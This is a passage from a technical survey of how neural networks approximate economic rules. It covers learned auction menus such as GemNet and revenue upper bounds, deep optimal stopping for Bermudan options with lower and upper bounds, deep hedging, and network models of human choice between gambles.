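More neurons or layers cannot reduce this error.

*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that these networks cannot approximate even $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which is convex and monotone. Raising one input of such a network never lowers the slope in another, but raising $x_2$ above $x_1$ lowers the maximum's slope in $x_1$ from 1 to 0. The same happens to the utility of a bidder who wants only one of two equally priced items, so replacing RochetNet's maximum with such a network would exclude valid auctions.

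Other designs can approximate all monotone functions. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four layers of ReLU neurons with non-positive weights are enough. Each layer's weights reverse the direction of the function, so an even number of layers keeps the network monotone. For example, two layers are enough to represent $\min(2x, 1) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - 2x)$. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that networks of depth 4 with step neurons and non-negative weights can also approximate all monotone functions, but finds that some of these functions need many more neurons than they would if negative weights were allowed.

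### GemNet: repairing menus for several bidders

Menus can also represent every compliant auction with several bidders. Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that an auction is incentive compatible exactly when each bidder receives their favourite option from a menu that does not depend on their own bid, and the chosen options never allocate an item more than once. The last condition is the difficult one because each bidder's choice affects what is left for the others.

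Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, train a network that takes the other bidders' bids and returns a menu, usually with 300 options. The training penalizes allocating an item more than once, but a few conflicts remain. If allocations of oversold items were scaled back, bidders could gain by misreporting, because each bidder's outcome would depend on the others' choices, which depend on that bidder's own bid through the others' menus.

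GemNet therefore changes the prices instead. Suppose bidder 1 takes item 1, and bidder 2 values the items at 0.5 and 0.7. Bidder 2's menu offers item 2 for 0.4 and both items for 0.8, which give utilities of 0.3 and 0.4, so bidder 2 chooses both and the two bidders conflict over item 1. Raising the price of the pair to 0.95 lowers its utility to 0.25, so bidder 2 takes only item 2. The new price must apply whatever bidder 2 bids, because the menu can't depend on bidder 2's own bid. For each set of bids by the others, a mixed-integer program therefore searches for the smallest price changes that remove the conflicts at every point on a grid of the bidder's possible values. A solution always exists, because the program can raise prices until the bidder prefers to buy nothing.

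Wang and colleagues cover bids between the grid points by limiting how fast the menus can change and adding a safety margin to the utilities. They conclude that the final auctions are exactly incentive compatible, but the conditions in their proof are too strict for a useful auction. At every grid point, the chosen option's utility must exceed every other option's by more than the grid spacing. With a spacing of 0.01, moving to the next grid point changes the difference between two options' utilities by at most 0.01, but switching from one option to the other would take a change of more than 0.02. Each bidder would therefore get the same option whatever they bid. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues use a shortcut that drops the margin at most grid points. These auctions do respond to bids, but the proof doesn't fully cover them, and two bidders might still be assigned the same item for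 some bids between grid points.

With two bidders and two items, GemNet earned 0.878, the same as the original RegretNet and more than AMenuNet's 0.863. With three bidders and three items, GemNet earned 1.675, compared with AMenuNet's 1.632.

### How close the learned auctions are to optimal

The revenue of a learned compliant auction is a lower bound on the best possible revenue, and Jiang and colleagues derive an upper bound. For every set of true values and every false bid, they take the amount a bidder would lose by making that bid, multiply it by a non-negative number, and add the result to the revenue. These amounts are never negative in a compliant auction, so the highest total that any allocation and payments could reach is at least the revenue of any compliant auction. If the multipliers balance in a certain way, the payments cancel, leaving a *virtual value* for each bidder and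 item. The total is then highest when each item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if none is positive.

With one bidder and one item, the best multipliers give a virtual value of $2v - 1$. The average of its positive part is 1/4, which proves that no compliant auction can earn more than 1/4 on average, the same as a fixed price of 0.5 earns.

For larger auctions, Jiang and colleagues use a neural network to choose the multipliers. They build the balance condition into the architecture, so every setting of the weights gives a valid bound, and poor training only makes it looser. Their method reproduces the known optimum in all seven of Yao's cases that they tested. The table compares their bound for two bidders and two items with the revenue of the learned auctions. The last row gives the better result of RegretNet and a successor, RegretFormer, as reported by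 Wang and colleagues.

| Two bidders, two items | Revenue | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal auction for each item separately | 0.833 | 0 |
| Affine maximizer (Curry and colleagues) | 0.868 | 0 |
| GemNet | 0.878 | 0 by design |
| *Upper bound for compliant auctions* | *0.892* | |
| RegretNet (Dütting and colleagues) | 0.878 | below 0.001 |
| RegretNet or RegretFormer | 0.908 | 0.0005 |

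No auction that satisfies the constraint can earn 0.908, so at least 0.016 of that revenue comes from violating it. This excess is about 30 times the measured regret, which may be an underestimate. The original RegretNet's revenue of 0.878 is below the limit for compliant auctions, and GemNet earned as much under far stricter incentive constraints. Both results support Dütting and colleagues' view that most of their improvement over earlier auctions was real.

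Jiang and colleagues put GemNet's revenue at about 0.876, which is 1.8% below the bound of 0.892. For three bidders and two items, GemNet earns 1.079 and the bound is 1.120. The true gaps are probably smaller, because the bounds come from a finite grid of values and fall as the grid gets finer. For one bidder and two items, a grid with 50 values per item gives a bound of 0.558, which is 1.6% above the true optimum of 0.549, and 200 values per item reduce it to 0.552. The bound of 0.892 also comes from a grid with 50 values per item, so the coarseness of the grid may account for most of the 1.8% gap.

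## Stopping rules: a density argument carried through to the value of the rule

In an auction, a tiny flaw in the rule can be expensive because bidders look for it and change their bids. An investor deciding when to exercise an option doesn't face this problem, because the decision doesn't affect share prices. This makes it much easier to prove that a rule close to the best one earns almost as much. *Deep optimal stopping* (Becker, Cheridito and Jentzen, 2018) gives such a proof for neural networks and also measures how much reward a trained network can still be missing.

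### An option with two exercise dates

A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike. With a strike of 100, exercising the option when the share costs 84 earns 16. A Bermudan option lets its holder exercise it on any one of several dates. A stopping rule determines on each date whether the holder exercises, using only the prices seen so far. The optimal stopping problem is to find the rule with the highest expected payoff.

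Suppose there are two dates and no interest. On the first date, the share price $S$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 100. By the second date it rises by 20 or falls by 10, with equal probability. After a rise the option is worthless, and after a fall it pays $110 - S$, so the average payoff from waiting, called the *continuation value*, is $(110 - S)/2$. Exercising at once pays $100 - S$, which is more if $S$ is below 90. The best rule earns 11.25 on average, compared with 10 for either always exercising on the first date or always waiting.

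If the holder uses a cut-off $c$ instead of 90, the average loss is $(c - 90)^2/80$.

| Cut-off | Wrong decisions | Average payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0% | 11.25 | 0 |
| 91 | 5% | 11.2375 | 0.0125 |
| 92 | 10% | 11.20 | 0.05 |
| 94 | 20% | 11.05 | 0.2 |

If a stopping rule is coded as 1 for "exercise" and 0 for "wait", every wrong cut-off has a uniform error of 1, no matter how close it is to the optimal one. The payoff still approaches the optimum as the cut-off approaches its optimal value. Halving the share of wrong decisions quarters the loss, because the remaining mistakes occur where exercising and waiting are worth nearly the same.

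Mistakes do not always lose this little. Suppose that in one case in 1,000, exercising pays 10,000 more than waiting. A rule that is wrong only in that case makes the right decision 99.9% of the time but loses 10 on average, nearly as much as the put is worth. Hornik and colleagues' theorem shows that there are networks that make wrong decisions as rarely as we like. To conclude that such a network earns nearly the best reward, one also has to show that its mistakes lose little on average, which universal approximation alone does not establish.

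If no mistake lowers the payoff by more than $B$, the step is easy, because decisions that are wrong with probability $p$ lower the expected payoff by at most $Bp$. In the example $B$ is 5, so the cut-off of 94 lowers it by at most 1. Many payoffs have no upper limit, so Becker and colleagues assume only that the expected payoff on each date is finite. Then the part of the expected payoff that comes from a set of states shrinks to zero as the probability of the set does.

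### From close decisions to close values

Let the dates be $0, 1, \dots, N$. The state $X_n$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the prices of $d$ shares, and contains everything from the past that matters for the future. Becker and colleagues write a stopping rule as a sequence of decisions $f_n(X_n)$, each 1 for "stop" or 0 for "continue". The rule stops at the first 1, and $f_N$ is always 1.

Consider one date $n$ and suppose that the later decisions are already in place. Stopping pays $g(n, X_n)$, and continuing pays a random reward $R$ that depends on the later decisions. A decision $f$ then earns

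$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(n,X_n)\,f(X_n) + R\,(1 - f(X_n))\big].$$

The following argument, a slight simplification of theirs, shows that some network comes within any tolerance of the best decision.

1. Let $A$ be the set of states in which the best decision is to stop. This set may be very irregular, but it contains a closed and bounded set $K$ such that stopping only in $K$ costs as little as desired.
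2. Give every state the score $\max\{1 - j\,\Delta(\mathbf{x},K),\, -1\}$, where $\Delta(\mathbf{x},K)$ is the distance to $K$. The score is 1 on $K$ and falls continuously to −1 at distance $2/j$.
3. By Leshno and colleagues' theorem, some ReLU network stays within 1/2 of this score on any bounded region. Choose a region so large that the states outside it hardly contribute to the expected reward.
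4. Stop whenever the network's output is at least 0. Inside the region, this agrees with stopping in $K$ except possibly in the band of width $2/j$ around $K$. As $j$ grows, the band shrinks to nothing, and so does the reward at stake in it.

Cybenko used a similar band to control where a network misclassifies points, but here the band limits the loss from wrong decisions. For the put, $K$ is the interval from 80 to 90. With $j = 1$, the score falls from 1 at a price of 90 to −1 at 92. Any network within 1/2 of the score can decide wrongly only between those prices, so it loses at most 0.05.

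The total loss is at most the sum of the losses allowed at each date. Suppose the later decisions earn $\delta$ less than the best later rule. Making the ideal decision at date $n$ and then following those later decisions loses at most $\delta$ overall. The best decision at date $n$, given the later ones, does at least as well. If a network's decision earns within $\epsilon$ of that best decision, the rule from date $n$ onwards loses at most $\delta + \epsilon$. With nine decisions and a tolerance of 0.01 for each, the total loss is at most 0.09.

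So for every tolerance, some networks give a stopping rule whose reward is within that tolerance of the best possible. The networks are dense in value as well as dense as functions. The proof is simple partly because stopping decisions do not affect prices. If they did, an early mistake could lead to states where the later networks give bad decisions.

### Training backwards with a smooth output

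As with the voting axioms, training needs an output that changes smoothly with the weights. Becker and colleagues therefore apply a logistic function, which gives a stopping probability $F$ between 0 and 1. On each simulated path the reward is $gF + R(1 - F)$, and gradient ascent raises its average. After training, they stop if $F$ is at least 1/2.

At a price of 84, for example, exercising the put pays 16. Waiting pays 26 if the price then falls and 0 if it rises. Raising $F$ by 0.01 changes the reward by −0.10 on a falling path and by 0.16 on a rising one. The average change is 0.03, so training moves towards exercising without needing to calculate the continuation value of 13.

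Allowing random decisions does not change the best achievable reward. In each state the expected reward is linear in $F$, so it reaches its maximum at $F = 0$ or $F = 1$.

Training starts at the last date at which there is a choice and works backwards, so the later decisions that determine $R$ are always available. Each date has its own network with two hidden layers of $d + 40$ neurons. Becker and colleagues give each network the $d$ prices and the payoff from exercising now. The payoff adds no information, since the prices determine it, but including it made training more efficient. For an option on five shares, they trained on about 25 million simulated paths.

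### Bounding the best value from both sides

Since density does not guarantee that training succeeds, Becker and colleagues afterwards estimate a lower and an upper bound on the best possible reward.

The lower bound comes from running the learned rule on about four million new paths. No rule can earn more on average than the best one, so the learned rule's average payoff estimates a lower bound on the best value. The paths have to be new because the networks may have adapted to chance features of the training paths.

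The upper bound starts from an investor who knows all future prices. With the two-date put, this investor exercises at once if the price is about to rise and waits if it is about to fall. The average payoff is 15, a valid upper bound but far above 11.25. The dual method, developed in the early 2000s by Rogers and by Haugh and Kogan, removes the advantage of foresight by requiring the investor to take a side bet.

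Suppose that, at a price of 84, an investor who waits loses 13 on the bet if the price falls and wins 13 if it rises. Waiting then yields 26 − 13 = 13 if the price falls and 0 + 13 = 13 if it rises. The clairvoyant investor can do no better than take the larger of 16 from stopping and 13 from waiting, as the best ordinary rule does. With such a bet at every price, the upper bound is exactly 11.25.

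In general, let $M_n$ be the total cost of the bets up to date $n$, starting from 0, where each bet has an average cost of zero given what has happened so far. Such a process is called a martingale. Without foresight, the bets change no stopping rule's expected reward, so the best value is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0\le n\le N}\big(g(n,X_n) - M_n\big)\Big].$$

Becker and colleagues derive the bets from the learned rule. They take 1,024 new paths and, for options, simulate 16,384 continuations from each date on each path to estimate the continuation values. Suppose training on the two-date put had produced the cut-off of 94. The lower estimate would be about 11.05 and the upper about 11.25, so even without knowing the best cut-off, we could conclude that the rule loses at most about 0.2 compared with the best rule.

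Their main test is an option that pays the amount by which the highest of $d$ share prices exceeds 100. All the shares start at 100, and the holder can exercise the option on any of ten dates over three years, including the first day.

| Shares | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | 95% interval for the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.895 | 13.903 | 13.880 to 13.910 |
| 5 | 26.156 | 26.162 | 26.138 to 26.174 |
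| 50 | 69.582 | 69.889 | 69.560 to 69.945 |
| 500 | 116.235 | 116.616 | 116.210 to 116.685 |

For two shares, a calculation on a grid of prices gives 13.902. Such grids work for up to about three shares. Beyond that, the curse of dimensionality makes them too large. For 500 shares, the interval is 0.4% wide, and the whole computation took about 21 minutes on one graphics card.

In another test, the best decision depends on the entire past of a random path, so the state consists of 100 numbers. The reward is the height of the path when one stops. In one version, the path is a straight line with a random slope. The best rule is to stop after the first of 100 steps if the path has gone down, and otherwise to wait until the end. This rule earns 0.395 on average, and Becker and colleagues' interval for that value is 0.394 to 0.395.

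The gap was wider for a bond that the issuer may repay early and that is linked to 30 weakly correlated shares. The interval for the issuer's lowest expected cost runs from 71.83 to 72.76, a width of 1.3% of the value. The gap alone does not show whether the rule or the dual bound is responsible.

Qian (2026), in *Auditing LLM Program Search for Bermudan Stopping with Primal–Dual Certificates*, shows that a loose bound can be very misleading. Qian compared exercise rules that a language model wrote as programs with a standard regression rule. For six puts on a single share, the average gap between the regression rule's lower and upper bounds was 9.7% of the strike. An accurate grid calculation showed that the rule lost only about 0.1% of the strike, so 99% of the gap came from the upper bound. Qian used 16 continuations per point, far fewer than Becker and colleagues, which probably explains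 part of the bound's looseness. These puts were also a weak test, because never exercising early would have lost only about 0.2% of the strike.

One can decide which of two rules is better by running both on the same simulated prices, without an upper bound. In Qian's comparisons, none of the programs the search selected consistently beat the regression rule.

### How large the networks must be

Becker and colleagues' density theorem sets no limit on the number of neurons. Gonon (2022), in *Deep neural network expressivity for optimal stopping problems*, proves a limit for the value function, which gives the best expected reward from each state onwards. For a root mean square error of $\epsilon$, a ReLU network with at most

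$$\kappa\, d^{\,q}\, \epsilon^{-r}$$

nonzero weights and biases is enough, where $\kappa$, $q$ and $r$ do not depend on $d$ or $\epsilon$. The size therefore grows only polynomially with the number of shares. The theorem requires that reasonably small networks can also approximate the payoff and the way prices move from one date to the next. Many standard financial models meet these conditions.

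The reason is that one can unroll the calculation of the value function into a network. For the two-date put, the value at price $S$ is

$$\max\big\{100 - S,\ \tfrac12\max(0,\,80 - S) + \tfrac12\max(0,\,110 - S)\big\},$$

which ReLU neurons can compute exactly. If prices can move in infinitely many ways, an average over a fixed random sample of moves can replace the exact expectation. As in Barron's proof, the accuracy of such an average need not deteriorate with the number of dimensions.

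But the samples multiply from date to date. With 100 sampled moves at each of nine dates, the unrolled network contains $10^{18}$ copies of the payoff calculation. This size still counts as polynomial because the theorem keeps the number of dates fixed. The networks that Becker and colleagues trained are far smaller, so Gonon's theorem does not by itself explain their accuracy.

Gonon's result also concerns how close functions are, so a further step is needed to draw a conclusion about the value of a rule. *Neural network regression for Bermudan option pricing* (Lapeyre and Lelong, 2019) provides this step for rules that exercise when the payoff is at least the estimated continuation value. Such a rule makes a mistake only if the payoff lies between the true continuation value and the estimate, so a mistake never costs more than the error in the estimate. At a price of 92, exercising the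 put pays 8 and waiting is worth 9. An estimate of 7.5 leads the holder to exercise and lose 1, which is less than the estimation error of 1.5. An estimate of 12 has a larger error but leads to the right decision. Over several dates, the total loss is at most the sum of the average errors in the continuation values.

For problems where one may stop at any time, *Neural Network Convergence for Variational Inequalities* (2025) proves that a single sequence of networks converges to the solution on every bounded region. This is again an existence result.

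### What is known about convergence

Lapeyre and Lelong prove that their method converges to the best value as the networks and the number of paths grow, provided training finds the weights with the smallest error. They acknowledge that finding these weights is difficult and that they know of no full proof that stochastic gradient descent converges under realistic assumptions.

Bayer, Belomestny and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized optimal stopping algorithms and their convergence analysis*, study smooth stopping probabilities like those that Becker and colleagues use in training. They show that the lost reward falls with the number of training paths $m$ at a rate of at least

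$$m^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha(1+\rho))}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how rich the class of rules is, and $\alpha$ is larger if the payoff and the continuation value are rarely close. In the two-date example $\alpha$ is 1, so if $\rho$ is close to 0, using a thousand times as many paths reduces the loss roughly a hundredfold. The result assumes that the class contains a nearly optimal rule and that the optimizer finds the best rule for the sample.

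In *Deep Learning for the Multiple Optimal Stopping Problem*, Laurière and Talbi (2025) extend the analysis to stopping several processes, such as selling several assets at different times. With 20 assets, a seller has over a million combinations to choose from on a given date. Their faster method sells at most one asset per date, which leaves 21 options, and their error analysis includes the error this restriction adds. As in White's method of sieves, the number of neurons must grow more slowly than the number of samples. They again define the training step as finding the exact minimum.

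*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (Jeong and Hong, 2026) maximizes the average reward over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, instead of the overall average. Once one extra number is fixed, this becomes an ordinary stopping problem with a modified payoff, so the density argument applies to it too. The paper also proves that, under regularity conditions, training reaches weights at which the gradient is small. Those weights need not be close to the best, since gradients can also be tiny far from the optimum, as they are for parity.

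In *DeepMartingale*, Ye and Wong (2025) train networks to choose the side bets, which produces the upper bound directly. Poor training can only loosen the bound, as with Jiang and colleagues' upper bound for auctions. Ye and Wong prove that the bound converges to the best value if the minimization succeeds and that, for a class of price models, the networks need to grow only polynomially with the number of shares. *Duality and DeepMartingale for High-Dimensional Optimal Switching* (2026) extends the approach to decisions that one can change repeatedly, such as turning a power plant on and off.

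### Deep hedging

A bank that has sold an option can reduce its risk by trading the underlying shares. A hedging rule takes the market data on each date and returns the number of shares to hold. Buehler and colleagues introduced neural networks for such rules in *Deep Hedging* (2018). As *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) explains, the networks learn to maximize a risk-adjusted measure of profit and loss that accounts for transaction costs.

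The density argument has the same two parts as for stopping rules. Networks can approximate the best holdings, and small changes in the holdings must produce small changes in the risk-adjusted result. For example, if the price moves by 10, holding 0.52 shares instead of 0.50 changes the profit by 0.2 before costs. Under suitable conditions on the prices, costs and risk measure, the networks' best result therefore approaches the best result of any hedging rule as the networks grow. The argument needs no threshold because the output is already a number of shares, but it assumes that the bank's trades do not move prices.

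## Models of human choice: using flexible networks to compare theories

In voting, auctions and stopping problems, researchers use networks to search for a rule that does well by some standard. Psychologists instead look for the rule that people already follow, using noisy and limited observations of their choices. A network can help with this even if nobody can interpret it. A flexible network gives an estimate of how well any theory could predict people's choices, and networks restricted to fit a theory's assumptions show how much each assumption reduces accuracy.

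### From expected value to an unrestricted network

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) studied choices between two gambles, such as $10 for certain or a 50% chance of $24. They define a theory as a function that takes the payoffs and probabilities of gambles A and B and returns $P(A)$, the probability that a person chooses A. Citing Cybenko and Hornik, they note that neural networks can approximate functions, so networks could help automate the search for theories.

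Earlier data sets covered fewer than 300 pairs of gambles. Peterson and colleagues used 9,831 pairs, most of them from a collection that Bourgin (2019) presented in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. That collection contains over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems. Peterson and colleagues arranged theories in a series of classes, each dropping an assumption made by the previous one.

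| Class | Formula | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $V(A) = \sum_i x_i p_i$ | payoffs and probabilities count at face value |
| Expected utility | $V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$ | probabilities count at face value |
| Prospect theory | $V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$ | each outcome adds its own product |
| Value-based | $V(A) = f(\mathbf{x}_A, \mathbf{p}_A)$ | a gamble's value does not depend on the alternative |
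| Context-dependent | $P(A) = g(\mathbf{x}_A, \mathbf{p}_A, \mathbf{x}_B, \mathbf{p}_B)$ | none, except that $g$ is differentiable |

In the first four classes, a softmax turns values into choice probabilities, so $P(A)$ is proportional to $e^{\eta V(A)}$. With a larger $\eta$, people choose the option with the higher value more consistently. In the example, the gamble has an expected value of $12, against $10 for the certain amount. But with the utility function $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the certain $10 is worth 3.16 and the gamble 2.45, so for $\eta = 1$ the theory predicts that 67% of people take the certain amount.

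The architecture enforces each assumption. For expected utility, a small network takes a single payoff and returns its utility. The rest of the model follows the formula, multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the products, so gradient descent can change only the shape of $u$ and the value of $\eta$. For prospect theory, a second small network computes $\pi$.

An example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows a pattern of choices that expected utility rules out. Most people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice divides both winning probabilities by four, which cannot reverse a preference under expected utility. Prospect theory allows the reversal. With $u(x) = x$ and the weights $\pi(1) = 1$, $\pi(0.8) = 0.6$, $\pi(0.25) = 0.29$ and $\pi(0.2) = 0.25$, the 4,000 option has a lower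 value than the 3,000 option in the first choice (2,400 against 3,000) but a higher value in the second (1,000 against 870).

Value-based theories have a less obvious limit. If $p$ is the probability of choosing A over B, then under the softmax its log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, equal $\eta\,(V(A) - V(B))$. Suppose A pays $21 or $1 with equal chances, B pays $20 or $0, also with equal chances, and C pays $10 for certain. If 90% of people choose A over B, and people split evenly between A and C, every value-based theory predicts that only 10% choose B over C. This is implausible because B is just a dollar worse than A. People can easily see that A is better than B, and a context-dependent theory can treat that comparison separately.

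### What density adds to the comparison

Universal approximation applies to each class separately. Large enough networks can approximate every continuous $g$ and, on a bounded range of payoffs, every continuous utility function. If the error in $u$ is at most $e$ at every payoff, the value of a gamble changes by at most $e$, because the probabilities add up to 1. The difference between two gambles' values then changes by at most $2e$, and $P(A)$ changes by at most $\eta e/2$, because the logistic function's slope is at most 1/4. Networks for $u$ can therefore approximate, as closely as desired, the choice probabilities of every expected utility theory with this choice rule and a continuous $u$.

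This makes a failure more informative. If a theory with a particular formula for $u$ predicts badly, either the formula or the assumption behind it could be wrong. But if even the best network in the whole class predicts badly, a different utility function will not help, provided that training found nearly the best weights and there was enough data.

The same reservation applies to the unrestricted class. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and some other model might predict better. Peterson and colleagues therefore describe its accuracy as a lower bound on the best possible performance.

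### Which assumptions cost accuracy

Peterson and colleagues trained each class on up to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others, averaging over 50 runs. The expected utility network predicted the majority's choice in 81.41% of problems, the prospect theory network in 82.33% and the unrestricted network in 84.81%. The mean squared error in $P(A)$ fell more between prospect theory and value-based theories than between expected utility and prospect theory. It fell most when the networks allowed for context, which meant dropping the assumption that people value each gamble on its own.

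The learned functions resembled those in earlier work. Utility rose more slowly at higher payoffs and differed between gains and losses. The weighting function overweighted medium to low probabilities, though less than in most earlier studies. The learned utility function predicted choices better than every formula theorists had proposed, and a quarter of the data was enough to learn it.

To find out which part of the context matters, Peterson and colleagues still multiplied utilities $u$ by probability weights $\pi$, as in prospect theory, but let both depend on more information. Letting utilities depend on the other outcomes of the same gamble hardly helped, but letting them depend on the outcomes of both gambles helped a lot. Letting the weights depend on the probabilities of both gambles as well added little.

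They then built a readable theory with these features. It has two utility functions and two weighting functions, and networks that take both gambles as input determine how to mix them. When one gamble is better throughout, the theory instead predicts a fixed, learned probability of choosing the worse one. This mixture predicted the majority's choice in 84.15% of problems, nearly as often as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. The unrestricted network served mainly as a benchmark. It showed that a better theory was possible and which problems the old ones failed on. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, where a deep network again predicted choices better than the leading theories.

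### Why restricted theories win when data are few

With only as much data as earlier experiments provided, the most accurate model was instead BEAST, a psychological model that combines expected value with four kinds of simulated outcomes. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version of prospect theory, was also more accurate than the plain version on small data sets, but slightly less accurate on large ones.

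A simplified calculation shows how such a reversal happens. For a model that is linear in its $k$ parameters, fitting $N$ noisy observations adds an error of about $\sigma^2 k/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.01. A restricted theory has 5 parameters and a mean squared error of 0.003 even with the best parameters, while a flexible model has 200 parameters and can match the true rule exactly.

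| Problems in the data | Error of the restricted theory | Error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 0.0032 | 0.0074 |
| 650 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| 9,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |

With 270 problems, the flexible model fits too much of the noise. The same risk is why a network's size must not grow too fast as the amount of data increases. So if a simple theory predicts better than a flexible model on a small data set, that is weak evidence that people follow a simple rule. Peterson and colleagues suspect that a shortage of data has kept psychological theories simpler than human behaviour.

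Bourgin combined the two approaches by first training a network to imitate BEAST on invented problems and then adjusting it to fit real choices. The network starts with a reasonable theory and moves away from it where it doesn't fit the data.

### The same networks on another group of people

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether what such networks learn carries over to other people. They compared the full online collection with a laboratory data set in which 446 participants at two Israeli universities made choices in 150 problems. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, on problems the models were not trained on. The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, also received quantities that psychologists consider important. The pretrained network is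 Bourgin's.

| Model | Source of the training data | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Pretrained network | laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | online | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Pretrained network | online | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted network of Peterson and colleagues | online | 2.01 | 1.33 |

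The network trained on laboratory data is typically off by 7 percentage points on laboratory choices, but by 17 on online choices. A network trained on online data also predicts laboratory choices poorly, even though the online data set is almost a hundred times as large. Every model does much better on the data set it was trained on, so overfitting by one kind of network cannot explain the gap.

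The online column also suggests that the flexible network is an imperfect benchmark. Without pretraining, Bourgin's network had an error of 1.30, so even with thousands of problems it had not reached the best possible prediction. The higher error of Peterson and colleagues' network is weaker evidence, because Thomas and colleagues included problems with unstated probabilities, which that network's inputs do not describe. Even the best possible error is above zero, because only about 20 people answered each problem, five times in a row. If people are evenly divided and each sticks to one choice, chance alone gives the observed share a variance of 0.25/20, or 1.25 on the table's scale. If all the choices are independent, the variance is 0.25 on that scale.

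Thomas and colleagues found that the laboratory and online networks disagreed most on problems in which one gamble is clearly better. The clearest case is *stochastic dominance*, where one gamble offers at least as high a chance as the other of reaching any given amount, and a higher chance for some amounts. In the laboratory, people chose the dominant gamble 84% to 100% of the time in nearly all such problems. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

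Their explanation is that online participants chose more randomly. They modelled 27.6% of them as guessing, and multiplied the log odds of everyone else's choices by 0.62, which pulls the probabilities towards 50%. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% choose the better gamble, the shrunken log odds give 86%, and including the guessers gives

$$0.724 \times 0.86 + 0.276 \times 0.5 \approx 0.76.$$

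With this change, the laboratory network's error on online choices fell from 2.77 to 1.53, closing about 70% of the gap to the pretrained online network. That is a large improvement for two added parameters, although Thomas and colleagues estimated both from the online data. The data contain only the share of people choosing each gamble, so they cannot show whether a quarter of participants guessed or everyone was sometimes careless. The laboratory and online groups also differed in country, payment and number of repetitions. Thomas and colleagues do not treat the laboratory data as the standard of truth, since laboratory participants often fail attention checks too.

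### What a rule from one population represents

Hornik's theorem for measurable functions shows that a good network exists for a fixed target and a fixed distribution of inputs, but the target differs between these two data sets. More answers from the same online workers would bring a network closer to the rule those workers follow, including their guesses, but would not make it more accurate for students in a laboratory. The "best achievable prediction" is also the best only for one population in one setting.

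Guessing could also distort the comparison between theories. Suppose 27.6% of people guess and everyone else prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Then 86% choose the preferred option in each pair. A value-based theory adds the log odds of the first two choices, so it must predict that 97.5% choose A over C. It therefore fails, even though no attentive person's valuation depends on context. Some of the accuracy that Peterson and colleagues gained by allowing context may come from this effect. They found similar results for individual participants, which counts against mixing different people as the only explanation, but one person's occasional guesses would have the same effect. Adding a guessing rate to every class of theory would show how much of the advantage remains.

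The readable mixture theory has the same weakness, but it is easier to see. The theory assigns a fixed probability to choosing a dominated gamble. This probability applies to 16% of the problems in the online collection, and the two populations differed most on those problems. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether the more restricted classes would transfer better than the unrestricted network.

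### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, took nearly the opposite approach, fitting a separate, very small network to each animal or person. In one of their tasks, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two actions. One is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, until the probabilities swap without warning. A *recurrent* network suits this task because it has a memory, made up of a few numbers that it updates after each trial based on the last action and reward. These numbers determine the probability of each action on the next trial.

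Ji-An and colleagues compared these networks with more than 30 classical models of learning. They matched the models by the number of quantities each one remembers, which for a network is its number of units, rather than by the number of fitted parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, and the classical models have 2 to 10. To keep the extra parameters from giving the networks an unfair advantage, they measured accuracy on trials they had not used for training or tuning.

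In every animal data set, a network with a given number of units predicted choices better than all classical models with the same number of remembered quantities. Two units were enough for the monkeys, and four for mice in a harder task. Larger networks did no better, so as far as these data can show, the tiny networks predicted choices about as well as possible. In three other tasks, with human participants, the best fit required 5 to 20 units, but networks with two to four units still predicted choices better than classical models with the same number of remembered quantities. Some of the improvements were small.

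The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per individual to outperform the classical models, whereas the human experiments had only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's data and then trained each small network to match the teacher's probabilities for one individual. For one mouse, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

When the network has a single unit, its memory amounts to one number $L$, the log odds of choosing action 1 over action 2. One can then read the strategy from a graph that plots the change in $L$ after each kind of trial against $L$ itself. Suppose a reward for action 1 changes $L$ by $0.3\,(2 - L)$. The reward raises $L$ by 0.9 when $L = -1$, by 0.3 when $L = 1$, and not at all when $L = 2$. The graph for these trials is a straight line, and its steepness is the learning rate, 0.3.

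The graph showed that one monkey did not use the Bayesian strategy that many theorists would consider ideal. A Bayesian learner who knows the task treats a missing reward for one action like a reward for the other. The monkey instead drifted towards indifference after missing rewards, as in simple reinforcement learning, where an action's value depends on the rewards it has produced. But the lines were curved, so the monkey's learning rate depended on how strongly it already preferred an action. None of the classical models had included this dependence.

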